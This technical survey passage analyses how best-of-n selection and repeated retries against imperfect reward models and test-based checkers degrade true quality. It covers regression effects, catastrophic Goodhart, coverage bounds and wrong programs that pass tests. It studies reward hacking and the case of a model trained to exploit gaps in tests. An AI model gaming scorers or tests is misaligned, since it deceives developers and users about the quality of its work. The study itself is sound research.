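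Over all 60 cases, the share of attempts that completed the task safely rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% with an error-free scorer. But in one group of tasks involving simulated human hands, the share fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75, and in a task that involved handing over a soda, it fell from 50% at 5 candidates to 10% at 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these cases because they showed the effect strongly, and the soda task had only ten attempts at each setting, so the drop was from five successes to one. The rising average is more reliable, but it could hide a serious decline in a particular kind of task.

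Sample counts from different experiments are not always comparable. The robot made a new choice every five control steps, in attempts of up to 200 steps, so "75 candidates" could mean up to 40 selections, each from 75 candidates. In the text experiments, n is the number of complete answers, and the system selects only once. A turning point measured in one set-up is therefore a poor guide to a safe sample count in another, so a developer who wants to use a large n has to measure the curve for their own generator, scorer and kind of request.

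## Why true quality turns down

Noise in the scores does not by itself make true quality fall as n grows. Whether it falls depends on how common very large errors are and on whether the errors are related to quality.

### Independent normal error

Suppose each draft's proxy reward is its true quality plus an error. Both are normally distributed, and they are independent, so knowing how good a draft is gives no information about its error. Gao and colleagues give the regression formula for this case. A draft with proxy reward s has an expected quality of

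μQ + (s − μQ − μE) · VQ / (VQ + VE),

where μQ and VQ are the mean and variance of quality, and μE and VE are those of the error. The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. If quality and error vary equally it is one half, so half of every gain in proxy reward is real.

In best-of-100, the winning score is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If quality and error each have a variance of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the winner scores 3.55 points above the average draft. Half of that lead, 1.77 points, is quality, and the rest is error. Choosing by quality alone would have gained 2.51 points. With 1,000 samples, the gain in quality rises to 2.29. If the error has four times the variance of quality, the gain at n = 100 is only 1.12, but it still grows with n. This kind of noise makes extra samples less valuable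 but never harmful.

The falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments therefore need another explanation. Gao and colleagues fit the formula R = d(α − βd) and attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to this simple regression effect, which reduces α. They attribute the falling term, −βd², mostly to extremal Goodhart, because selection moves the answers away from those the reward model was trained on. This is an interpretation of the curve, since the experiment did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

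### Errors with heavier tails

Normally distributed errors do little damage because extreme ones are so rare. An error of more than five standard deviations is less than 1% as likely as one of more than four. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability falls much more slowly. For example, if an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, it exceeds 11 about three-quarters as often as it exceeds 10. With such errors, a very high score is more likely to come from an ordinary draft with a huge positive error than from a very good draft with a moderate one.

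*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about how average quality changes when a rule picks at random among all options whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and that threshold rises. Best-of-n behaves similarly, since its winner usually comes from roughly the top 1/n of the base distribution. Both theorems assume that error and quality are independent.

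The first theorem covers heavy-tailed error. It requires that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for it. The tail of quality must also be thinner than the tail of the error, by a factor that grows faster than the threshold. Average quality then returns to the base average as the threshold rises, so the strictest selection is no better than picking a draft at random. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

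The second theorem covers error whose tail falls off faster than any exponential, such as normal or bounded error. With such error, average quality grows without limit if quality has no upper limit.

Exponential error falls between the cases the two theorems cover. If quality is normal with a variance of 1 and the error exceeds x with probability e^(−x), average quality rises to one point above the base average and stays there. The table compares the three cases, with quality measured from the base average and errors of similar overall size. The heavy-tailed error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1.

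| Drafts selected | Normal error | Exponential error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Top 3% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Top 0.004% | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Heavy-tailed error gives the best result under mild selection and the worst under strict selection, so a test with a small n would not reveal the problem. *Whether or Where?* (2026) finds the same three outcomes (continued improvement, levelling off and a return to the base average) when true reward is bounded and the error is independent.

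The theorems describe the limit of extreme selection, and results at a real budget can differ. Suppose a bug adds 100 points to one draft in 1,000, whatever its quality, and the scores are otherwise exact. This error is bounded, so quality must eventually grow without limit. If quality follows a standard normal distribution, best-of-100 gains about 2.3 points. Best-of-3,000 gains only 0.9, because the winner is usually one of about three drafts that the bug affected. The gain recovers to 1.5 at n = 10,000 and to 2.5 at n = 100,000, as the winner is chosen from more affected drafts. A developer who drew at most 3,000 samples would see the rise and the decline but not the recovery.

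In all these cases quality stays at or above the base average, even when selection gains nothing. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* contains a short proof that this holds whenever error is independent of quality. A draft with a given error passes the threshold only if its quality exceeds a certain level, and drafts above any level are at least as good, on average, as drafts in general. This is true for every possible error, so it is also true on average across errors. The same argument works for best-of-n, with the best competing score as the threshold.

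### Errors that depend on quality

True quality can fall below the base average only if the error depends on quality. Suppose 10% of the carpet answers recommend bleach and have a quality of −5, while the others have qualities around 0 and exact scores. For each bleach answer, the reward model adds or subtracts 20 points with equal probability. Its scores for bleach answers are right on average, but half of these answers score +15, above every other answer. Best-of-n returns a bleach answer whenever the sample includes one of the overrated ones, which happens 56% of the time at n = 16 and over 99% of the time at n = 100. A reward model can therefore be unbiased at every level of quality and still make selection worse than choosing at random.

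Making a reward model more accurate on some answers can cap the benefit of selection. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. For ordinary drafts, those within one standard deviation of average, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. For all other drafts, the score is exact. If the noise applied to every draft, the second theorem would guarantee unlimited improvement. Here, a draft can score above 10 either by having a quality above 10, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³, or by being ordinary and receiving an error of at least 9, which is rare but vastly more likely. The highest scores therefore go to ordinary drafts. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the drafts that pass it approaches one standard deviation above the base average, the best quality an ordinary draft can have, and not the base average itself,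 as Kwa and colleagues state. This is because better ordinary drafts need a smaller error to pass, and that advantage grows with the threshold.

Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and true quality probably explains the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light-tailed scores, and light-tailed error that is independent of quality would not produce a decline. They suggest that answers with large errors may tend to have features that people dislike, but acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavy-tailed errors. Their explanation is compatible with Gao and colleagues' extremal one. For example, if a reward model overrates very long answers, its error grows as answers get longer and worse.

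Few general results exist for dependent error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases. In the first, quality and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. As the threshold m rises, the average quality of the selected options approaches

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

measured from the base average. With c = 0 this is the regression formula again. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that quality varies more than error, which makes the slope positive for every possible covariance. A negative covariance then makes the slope steeper, because high-quality options tend to receive scores that are too low and must be better to pass the threshold.

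The slope can be negative if error varies more than quality. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so expected quality falls as the proxy score rises. Such a proxy is negatively correlated with quality, so even going from one sample to two lowers expected quality. When quality and error are jointly normal, expected quality is linear in the score, so it cannot rise and then fall. The measured turning points must therefore come from a departure from joint normality, such as heavy tails or an error that behaves differently among the highest-scoring answers.

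In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, quality is never negative and averages 1, while the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when quality is lowest. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected options falls to zero, the lowest possible value. They stress that it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, which is true at a given threshold, but fewer options then pass it. In their example, average quality ends up roughly equal to the share of options selected, whatever the tail, so selecting the top 1% gives an average of about 0.01. The tail therefore matters less for best-of-n, where n fixes the share. They prove that the worst outcome is possible, but they chose this form of dependence for mathematical reasons and did not measure it in a reward model.

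### Competition between correct and incorrect answers

Dependent error is easier to study on questions with right and wrong answers. If the error were distributed the same way for both kinds of answer, their scores would have the same spread and differ only in their averages. If the scores were also normally distributed, with a higher average for correct answers, accuracy would approach 100% as n grows. Yano and colleagues study what happens when the spreads differ.

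With normally distributed scores, accuracy improves at n = 2 if correct answers have the higher mean, but at very large n the highest score tends to come from the group with the larger standard deviation. Either group can have the higher mean and either can have the larger standard deviation, which gives four combinations. The last column shows how often each occurred among the problem instances in their data.

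| Higher mean score | Larger spread | Accuracy as n grows | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises towards 100% | 18% |
| Correct | Incorrect | Rises, then falls towards 0% | 71% |
| Incorrect | Correct | Falls, then rises towards 100% | 1% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Falls towards 0% | 10% |

The 71% covers all instances whose scores meet the conditions for an eventual decline, including many where the decline would come far beyond any practical n and some where the means differ only slightly. In 57% of instances, incorrect answers had the larger spread and correct answers had a mean score at least one point higher.

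The crossover formula in the previous section, n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)), comes from a rough, leading-order estimate of each group's highest score. The best of n normal scores lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. Setting μc + σc√(2 log n) equal to μw + σw√(2 log n) and solving for n gives n*.

Direct calculation shows that the formula for n* is rough. With a mean gap of 1, spreads of 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for incorrect ones, and half of all answers correct, the formula gives n* ≈ 259. But accuracy peaks at about 71% near n = 15, falls to about 64% by n = 259, and returns to its starting value of 50% only at around 2,800 samples. If only one answer in ten is correct, the best incorrect answer usually outscores the best correct one at every n, so the crossover never happens, although accuracy still rises at first. With spreads of 1 and 1.5, n* is about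 7, and the decline begins within the first ten or so samples when half the answers are correct. The formula is more useful for telling an early decline from an extremely late one than for choosing n.

Even so, the formula gives very different values of n* for real reward models. On GSM8K answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the RAMO reward model gave correct answers an average score of −2.8 and incorrect ones −4.0, with standard deviations of about 0.7 and 1.2. That puts n* at around 20. On MATH answers from Pythia-12B, a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model had a wider gap of 3.3 points and nearly equal standard deviations, 3.1 and 3.3. Its n* exceeds 10²⁵, so the formula predicts no observable decline. These figures summarise many problems, and RAMO's GSM8K scores were skewed towards low values, with shorter upper tails than a normal distribution, so the estimate of 20 could be well off.

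A rising average can hide declines on individual problems, as in the robot tasks described earlier. With the same Skywork model, accuracy over all problems rose from 33% at 32 samples to 37% at 8,192. On the subset where Yano and colleagues identified reward hacking, accuracy fell from 16% to under 4%. The problems in that subset were chosen because they showed a decline. Also, with 8,192 draws from a pool of 10,000 answers, a few top-scoring answers largely determine each result.

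Even when accuracy keeps rising with n, an imperfect reward model needs many more samples than a perfect verifier. If 10% of answers are correct and a perfect verifier chooses the answer, about seven more samples halve the failure rate. If a reward model chooses instead, and its scores for correct and incorrect answers are each normally distributed, the failure rate shrinks roughly as a power of n. For example, if the two groups have equal mean scores and the spread is 1.2 times as large for correct answers, halving the failure rate at large n takes about five times as many samples.

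The general argument does not require normally distributed scores. In most cases, when n is large enough, the selected answer comes from the group whose scores have the heavier upper tail. If that group is the correct answers, selection can keep improving even when the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed. A heavy tail in the overall scores is therefore not enough to predict a decline.

### How many times the curve can turn

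All these cases fit into a single formula. Let q(u) be the average true quality of outputs at rank u of the proxy reward, where u runs from 0 to 1. The winner's rank has density n·u^(n−1), so the average quality of best-of-n is

∫₀¹ q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

As n grows, best-of-n puts more weight on the top-scoring answers, so true quality increasingly depends on how good those answers are. *Whether or Where?* emphasises that the position of a defect in the ranking therefore determines the sample count at which it matters. If the top 5% of answers by score are bad, best-of-n returns one of them more than half the time from n = 14. If only the top 0.1% are bad, this happens from around n = 700. On PPE, a benchmark for reward models, the paper found that such defects at the top were concentrated in code generation.

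Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a theorem that, as selection gets stronger, average true quality either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one peak or trough. The theorem mainly requires that stronger selection always shift probability from lower-scoring outputs to higher-scoring ones, with a larger relative increase at each higher rank. Best-of-n meets this condition. The true reward need only be bounded, nonnegative and not zero everywhere.

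As stated, the theorem is too broad. Suppose quality is 1 for answers between ranks 0.4 and 0.7 and for the top 3%, and 0 for all others. Average quality is then 0.33 at n = 1, 0.39 at n = 2, 0.27 at n = 7 and 0.95 at n = 100, so the curve has a peak and a trough. The proof uses a result about averaging a fixed function, but applies it to a function that changes with n.

The conclusion does hold if q(u) turns at most once, for example if it rises up to some rank and then falls, because averaging with the best-of-n weights can remove turns but cannot add any. Many reward models may meet this condition, if they rank ordinary answers well and fail only at the top. Khalaf and colleagues built an artificial case of this kind from 60,000 answers to one prompt. The proxy matched the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher score meant lower quality. As expected, true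 quality rose with n and then fell.

If average true quality changes direction at most once as n grows, it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. It can rise and then fall only if quality declines towards the highest reward-model ranks, but such a decline doesn't guarantee an initial rise. For example, if quality rises only up to rank 0.2 and then falls steadily to zero at the top rank, choosing the higher-scoring of two samples gives a worse answer on average than taking a single sample.

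Despite its name, the "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" theorem of Khalaf and colleagues allows for imperfect proxies that never do harm. Steady improvement is one of its four shapes, and it occurs whenever average quality keeps rising up to the top rank. A proxy with independent normal error meets that condition, however noisy it is.

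## Why a reward model that is accurate on average can still fail

Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward model scores every output correctly except for a set of worthless outputs, which it scores 1 instead of 0. If the base model produces one of these outputs with probability 1 in 1,000, the reward model's mean squared error is only 0.001. But best-of-1,000 sampling draws at least one of them 63% of the time, and returns one if no other output scores as high.

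If the other outputs' true rewards range evenly from 0 to 1, best-of-31 averages a true reward of 0.94. Best-of-1,000 averages 0.37, less than the 0.50 of a single random sample. A developer could easily miss the problem, since a test on 500 ordinary outputs has a 61% chance of including none of the worthless ones.

### Error, coverage and regret

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) develop a general theory of this problem in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* They define the reward model's error, ε², as the mean squared difference between its score and the true reward over the base distribution. They judge a selection rule by its regret, which is the average true reward of a comparator minus that of the rule. The comparator is any better way of producing outputs, such as a hypothetical model that gives only excellent carpet advice.

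How well a rule can compete with the comparator depends on how often the base distribution produces the comparator's outputs. The coverage coefficient C is the average, over the comparator's outputs, of each output's probability under the comparator divided by its probability under the base distribution. A larger C means poorer coverage. If the comparator draws only from the best 1% of the base distribution and keeps the relative probabilities of those outputs, every ratio is 100, so C = 100.

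Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound that applies to every selection rule. For any rule, and any C from 16 up to the largest value that the base distribution allows, some combination of scores, true rewards and comparator gives a regret of at least

¼ · √(C · ε²).

With C = 100 and ε² = 0.001, this is 0.08.

Some loss is unavoidable, as the case of a reward model that gives every output the same score shows. Divide the outputs into 100 groups of equal base probability. Any selection rule will return outputs from at least one group no more than 1% of the time. Suppose the outputs in that group have true rewards 0.32 above their scores, and all other scores are correct. The mean squared error is only 0.001, but a comparator that always picks from that group earns about 0.31 more than the rule. The reward model has not overrated any output, so regret includes missed opportunities as well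 as exploits. The bound describes the worst case, and a rule may do much better on a particular problem.

### The two effects of a larger n

For best-of-n with rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that regret is at most a constant times

C · log(1/ε) / n + √(n · ε²),

provided n is at least a constant times C · log(1/ε). The first term falls as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an output as good as the comparator's. The second term grows, because selection can favour rarer outputs on which the reward model makes larger errors.

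The growing term comes from the amplification cap. Let w be the factor by which selection multiplies an output's probability. The average error among winners equals the base average of the product of w and the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ε times the square root of the base average of w². The base average of w² equals the average of w among winners, which cannot exceed n, so the average error among winners is at most ε√n.

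How close the error comes to this limit depends on which outputs the reward model overrates. Each reward model in the table has a mean squared error of 0.001, and its overrated outputs score above all others. The last three columns show how much the winner's score exceeds its true reward on average.

| Share of outputs overrated | Amount overrated | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
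| 10% | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Upper limit, √(n · ε²) | | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

For a given n, the most harmful errors are on outputs with a total probability of about 1/n. These outputs are just common enough to appear in most batches, but the reward model can make large errors on them without raising its mean squared error much. Huang and colleagues use a similar example, with a bad output of probability 1/(2n), to prove that the growing term can reflect a real loss in output quality.

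The two terms balance when n is roughly (C · log(1/ε) / ε)^(2/3), which gives a regret of at most about (C · ε² · log(1/ε))^(1/3). The constants are unknown, so this can't be used to choose n in a real system, but it does show how much a better reward model helps. Ignoring the logarithm, cutting the mean squared error by a factor of 1,000 lowers this upper bound by a factor of 10 and the general lower bound by a factor of about 32.

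A tighter proof could not remove this gap, because for every n, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with a small C where the regret of best-of-n is at least about ε^(2/3), again ignoring logarithms. The problem can differ from one n to the next, so the result leaves open whether a developer could do better by measuring true reward and tuning n for each prompt. The researchers doubt that anyone could find the right n for each prompt in practice.

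### Strict and average coverage

Best-of-n does better under a stricter notion of coverage, which uses the largest ratio of comparator to base probability, C_max, instead of the average ratio. The largest ratio can be much higher than the average. In one construction from the proofs, output number i has base probability 3/4^i. Suppose the comparator returns it with probability 1/2^i for the first ten outputs, and makes each later output 1,024 times as likely as the base distribution does. The average ratio is then 4.3 and the largest is 1,024.

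If C_max is small, a modest batch is enough to imitate the comparator by rejection sampling. This procedure accepts each sample with probability equal to the sample's ratio divided by C_max, so any accepted sample has exactly the comparator's distribution. Each draw has an overall acceptance probability of 1/C_max, so the chance of accepting nothing from n samples is at most e^(−n/C_max). Best-of-n returns a sample that scores at least as high as any sample accepted from the same batch.

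Since this chance of failure shrinks exponentially, n only has to be about C_max · log(1/ε). Regret is then at most about √(C_max · ε² · log(1/ε)), which matches the general lower bound except for the logarithm, so no other rule has a much better worst-case guarantee. When only the average ratio is small, the comparator may get part of its reward from outputs that are thousands of times rarer in the base distribution than in its own. The bound on what best-of-n loses by missing these outputs shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, and the larger n needed to find them also exposes the selection to more reward-model errors.

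The two notions coincide when answers are simply right or wrong and the comparator is the base distribution restricted to right answers. If a share p of the base model's answers is right, the ratio is 1/p for every right answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why best-of-n often did about as well as their more cautious algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, on benchmarks with checkable answers.

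### Success measured by win rate

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion, but they measure both success and the reward model's error differently. They define success as the win rate on true reward against single samples from the base distribution, with ties counting as half a win. The reward model's error is the probability e that the score and the true reward disagree about which of two random samples is better.

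They argue that these measures suit reward models learned from pairwise preferences, where nobody observes a numerical true reward. Doubling every score also changes the squared error, but not which response best-of-n selects.

With these measures, they prove that the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

n · e · log(1/e) + E(n / log(1/e)).

E(M) is the comparator's probability in excess of M times the base probability, summed over all outputs. A rule with an amplification cap of M cannot reproduce this excess. As before, one term grows with n and the other falls. Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound for all selection rules, which best-of-n matches up to a logarithmic factor if n is well chosen.

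A badly chosen n still leads to exploitation. In the opening example, the reward model disagrees with the true reward on only 0.2% of pairs, but the win rate of best-of-n falls from 94% at n = 31 to 37% at n = 1,000. Sriraman and Block therefore also propose a variant that does not get worse as n grows.

### Whether the disagreement is about the measure of success

Win rate is the average true reward of the selected outputs, with each reward expressed as its percentile rank in the base distribution.

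The change of scale from reward to win rate matters when a few outputs are far more valuable than the rest. Suppose one carpet answer in 10,000 removes the stain completely and has a reward of 1, while the others make it very slightly lighter or darker and have rewards near 0. Suppose also that a reward model recognises the best 1% of answers but cannot tell them apart. Best-of-1,000 then has a win rate of 99.5%, but only 1% of the answers it returns remove the stain. Win rate also counts an answer that ruins the carpet as one lost comparison, the same as an answer that is slightly too vague. For right-or-wrong answers, the two measures of success agree up to a constant factor.

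However, much of the disagreement comes from how the papers measure error. Huang and colleagues show that a large n can hurt best-of-n when coverage is good only on average. They construct a reward model whose score is always 1 minus the true reward. The common outputs all have true rewards close to 0.5, so the squared error is tiny, but the reward model misorders every pair of outputs whose true rewards differ, which is about 40% of all pairs. Assuming a small pairwise error rules this case out, whichever measure of success we use.

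Changing only the measure of error is enough to make best-of-n optimal for expected reward. If rewards are bounded and we measure error by the average absolute difference between score and true reward, the amplification cap limits the error among winners to n times the error in the base distribution. The rest of Sriraman and Block's argument, including the lower bound for other rules, then carries over almost unchanged.

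The difference arises because a small squared error is a stronger guarantee, which limits large errors more tightly than small ones. A rule that uses the gaps between scores, such as InferenceTimePessimism, can benefit from this, but best-of-n cannot because it uses only the order of the scores.

We can learn little from these guarantees about the reward models that developers use. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so Sriraman and Block's bound provides no information once n · e is above 1. At n = 64, this happens for any reward model that misorders more than about 1.6% of pairs. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models that misordered between 34% and 41% of pairs sampled from the language model they were meant to improve. If best-of-64 works with reward models like these, their errors must do less harm than the worst case allows.

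### A perfect ranking is enough

Razin and colleagues also prove that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is optimal for best-of-n at every n. In any batch of samples, the output it scores highest also has the highest true reward. Another reward model picking from the same batch cannot do better, so none can do better on average.

The scores can be wrong by any amount as long as they rank the outputs correctly. An extra sample then cannot lower the true reward of the selected output, because it replaces the previous best only if it is better. So if true reward falls as n grows, the reward model must have ranked some outputs wrongly.

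Unlike best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to all the likely outputs. When they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, such a reward model raised true reward more slowly than less accurate ones did.

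Even for best-of-n, the share of pairs a reward model misorders is a poor measure of the harm its errors cause. A reward model that orders the worse half of outputs at random and ranks everything else correctly misorders one pair in eight. This affects best-of-10 only when all ten samples come from the worse half, which happens about once in 1,000 batches. The reward model in the opening example misorders far fewer pairs but can do far more harm, because its errors are at the very top of the ranking.

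## Repeated attempts against a checker that sometimes passes wrong answers

Many verifiers only pass or fail an answer, without scoring it. A system with such a checker can keep trying until an answer passes and then return that answer, but a wrong answer may pass first. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives an example from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also cut off the decimals, turning 2.5 into 2, but it passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers.

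### The arithmetic for one problem

Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, t the chance that a correct answer passes, and f the chance that a wrong answer passes. An attempt is correct and passes with probability p·t, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1−p)·f. The share of passing answers that are correct is therefore

p·t / (p·t + (1−p)·f).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. The attempts are independent, so an answer to this problem that passes on the hundredth attempt is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the chance of returning a correct answer within N attempts is the share given by the formula multiplied by the chance that at least one attempt passes. This product never falls as N grows, and it levels off at that share. Scored selection can get worse with n because a larger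 batch in effect raises the pass mark, but here the pass mark stays fixed.

The table uses a checker that passes 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones.

| Chance that an attempt is correct | Average attempts until one passes | Correct among passing answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 95% |
| 10% | 7 | 67% |
| 1% | 17 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 2% |

A checker that is dependable on an easy problem is nearly useless on a very hard one. When 1% of attempts are correct, it takes 111 attempts on average to produce a correct answer that passes, and a wrong answer usually passes and ends the search long before that. At this difficulty, 90% of passing answers would be correct only if f, the share of wrong answers that pass, were about 0.1%.

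Rejecting correct answers does less harm if the system can try again. When f is zero, every passing answer is correct whatever the value of t, and a low t only means more attempts. With a single attempt, however, a correct answer that is rejected is lost. Iyengar examined a language model that judged software repairs for SWE-bench Verified. Submitting a repair only if the judge gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system could not try again after the judge rejected a good repair.

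### A mixture of easy and hard problems

More attempts can still make the returned answers less reliable across a set of problems. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of solving a problem in one half of the set and no chance in the other half. The table below shows the results with the same checker. Its two middle columns give shares of all problems.

| Maximum attempts per problem | Correct answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Correct among returned answers |
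|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 3.8% | 86% |
| 5 | 45.5% | 13.8% | 77% |
| 10 | 47.3% | 22.7% | 68% |
| 50 | 47.4% | 48.8% | 49% |
| Unlimited | 47.4% | 52.6% | 47% |

Correct answers roughly double, but wrong ones rise from about 4% to 53% of all problems. Nearly all the solvable problems get a passing answer within a few attempts. After that, almost every remaining problem is unsolvable, and each further attempt has a 5% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes. Later passes are therefore less reliable, even though the checker has not changed. An answer that passes on the first attempt is correct 86% of the time, compared with 45% on the fifth and 2% on the eleventh.

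Real problem sets are mixed in a similar way. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark in an average of 27% of attempts. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them at least once. Iyengar calculates that the true figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Whether extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. In the two-group example, if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the best limit is four attempts. If it does four times as much harm, the best limit is one. If it does more than six times as much harm, it is better not to use the system.

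Stroebl and colleagues measured this trade-off on HumanEval, using its standard tests as the checker and a much larger test suite, HumanEval+, to decide which programs were correct. The share of wrong programs among those that passed the standard tests rose with the number of attempts. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. They assumed this ratio, and at low ratios the best number was much higher for some models.

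They also fitted a two-group model to Llama 3.1 8B's results. In this model, each attempt has an 87% chance of solving the task for 58% of the tasks and a 13% chance for the rest, and the tests pass a quarter of the wrong programs. Allowing unlimited attempts instead of one raises the share of tasks that end with a correct program from 56% to 72%, and the share that end with a wrong program that passed the tests from 11% to 28%.

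Because of this ceiling, a weak model cannot catch up with a strong one through any number of retries if the strong model's first attempt is correct more often than the weak model's passing answers are. Stroebl and colleagues found that some of the weaker models they tested could not catch up with GPT-4o for this reason.

On HumanEval, Iyengar found that f, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o, probably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. Stronger models still had a smaller share of wrong programs among those that passed, because they make far fewer mistakes. For example, if all correct programs pass, a model that is right 90% of the time with an f of 31% has 97% correct among its passing programs, while a model that is right 10% of the time with an f of 1.5% has 88%. Because f varies between models, a developer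 who switches to a new model has to measure it again.

### When the checker is a learned scorer

Many questions have no test suite, so the system has to rely on a vote or a learned scorer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per MATH problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried three ways of choosing the final answer: a majority vote, a reward model, and a vote weighted by reward-model scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from choosing a correct answer on 40.5% of problems to 41.4%.

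Majority voting cannot select a correct answer that appears in only 1% of samples, but a good scorer could if the answer came from sound reasoning rather than a lucky guess. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to the easier GSM8K problems and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, so a better scorer would have had sound reasoning to detect.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained an early verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model that predicted whether a GSM8K solution was correct, and returned the solution with the highest predicted probability. Accuracy improved up to 400 samples per problem and then fell, which they attribute to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. The training labels recorded only whether the final answer was right, so some solutions with flawed reasoning counted as correct. With 100 samples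 per problem, the 6-billion-parameter system still slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the answer raised accuracy further. The best number of voters was three to five out of 100 samples, and about 30 out of 3,200.

The pass/fail formula also applies to scorers like this one, because setting a pass mark turns a scorer into a pass/fail checker. Raising the mark lowers both t and f, and plotting t against f for every mark gives the scorer's ROC curve. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that on a single problem with right and wrong answers, this curve and p fully determine the accuracy of both best-of-n and retrying until an answer reaches a fixed mark.

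In the formula, t and f matter only through their ratio, t/f. As the mark becomes stricter, both usually shrink towards zero and their ratio approaches the slope m of the curve at that end. Accuracy then approaches

p·m / (p·m + 1 − p),

and best-of-n approaches the same limit as n grows. For a problem that the model solves on 20% of attempts, a slope of 18 gives a limit of 82%. A slope of 1 gives 20%, no better than a single attempt, and a slope of 0.25 gives 6%. If some correct answers outscore every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

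If higher-scoring answers are always at least as likely to be correct as lower-scoring ones, sampling until an answer reaches a suitable score threshold is at least as accurate as best-of-n with the same average number of samples. Any advantage disappears as that number grows.

Accuracy with few samples is a poor guide to the limit it approaches as n grows. Dorner and colleagues prove that two scorers can give almost identical accuracy up to any chosen n, but that with more samples accuracy can approach 0% for one and 100% for the other. In one of their experiments, several verifiers performed almost equally well on a GSM8K question up to three samples and then diverged.

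### The quality of real checks

Software tests are among the best checks available outside formal mathematics, but audits keep finding wrong programs that pass them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses an audit of 877 repairs that had passed the SWE-bench Verified checks. When the auditors ran all the developers' available tests, 68 repairs (8%) failed. Automatically generated tests showed that 260 repairs behaved differently from the reference repair, and the developers' tests had missed 215 of these. A difference is not always an error, since the reference may include behaviour that nobody asked for. The auditors examined 77 of the differing repairs by hand and found 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not determine whether the other 51 were correct.

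Some test suites miss even crude errors. In Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard* (2026) found that deleting a single statement was enough to pass the tests for 59 bugs, 9% of those it could use. Carefully designed tests can be much more reliable. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 repairs that passed its tests but differed from the reference, and judged only four (1.9%) to be wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a way to strengthen a weak suite by generating deliberately wrong repairs and using the ones that pass to identify missing tests.

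For a new problem, someone must first write the tests. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) asked coding agents to write tests from a specification and measured how many deliberately altered programs those tests caught. The agents struggled to write strong test suites.

The error rates in these audits are the share of passing programs that are wrong, not f, and they depend on which systems wrote the programs and how often they tried. With the same tests, that share would rise if a system kept retrying the problems it had failed, and it could rise further if training taught the model to exploit gaps in the tests.

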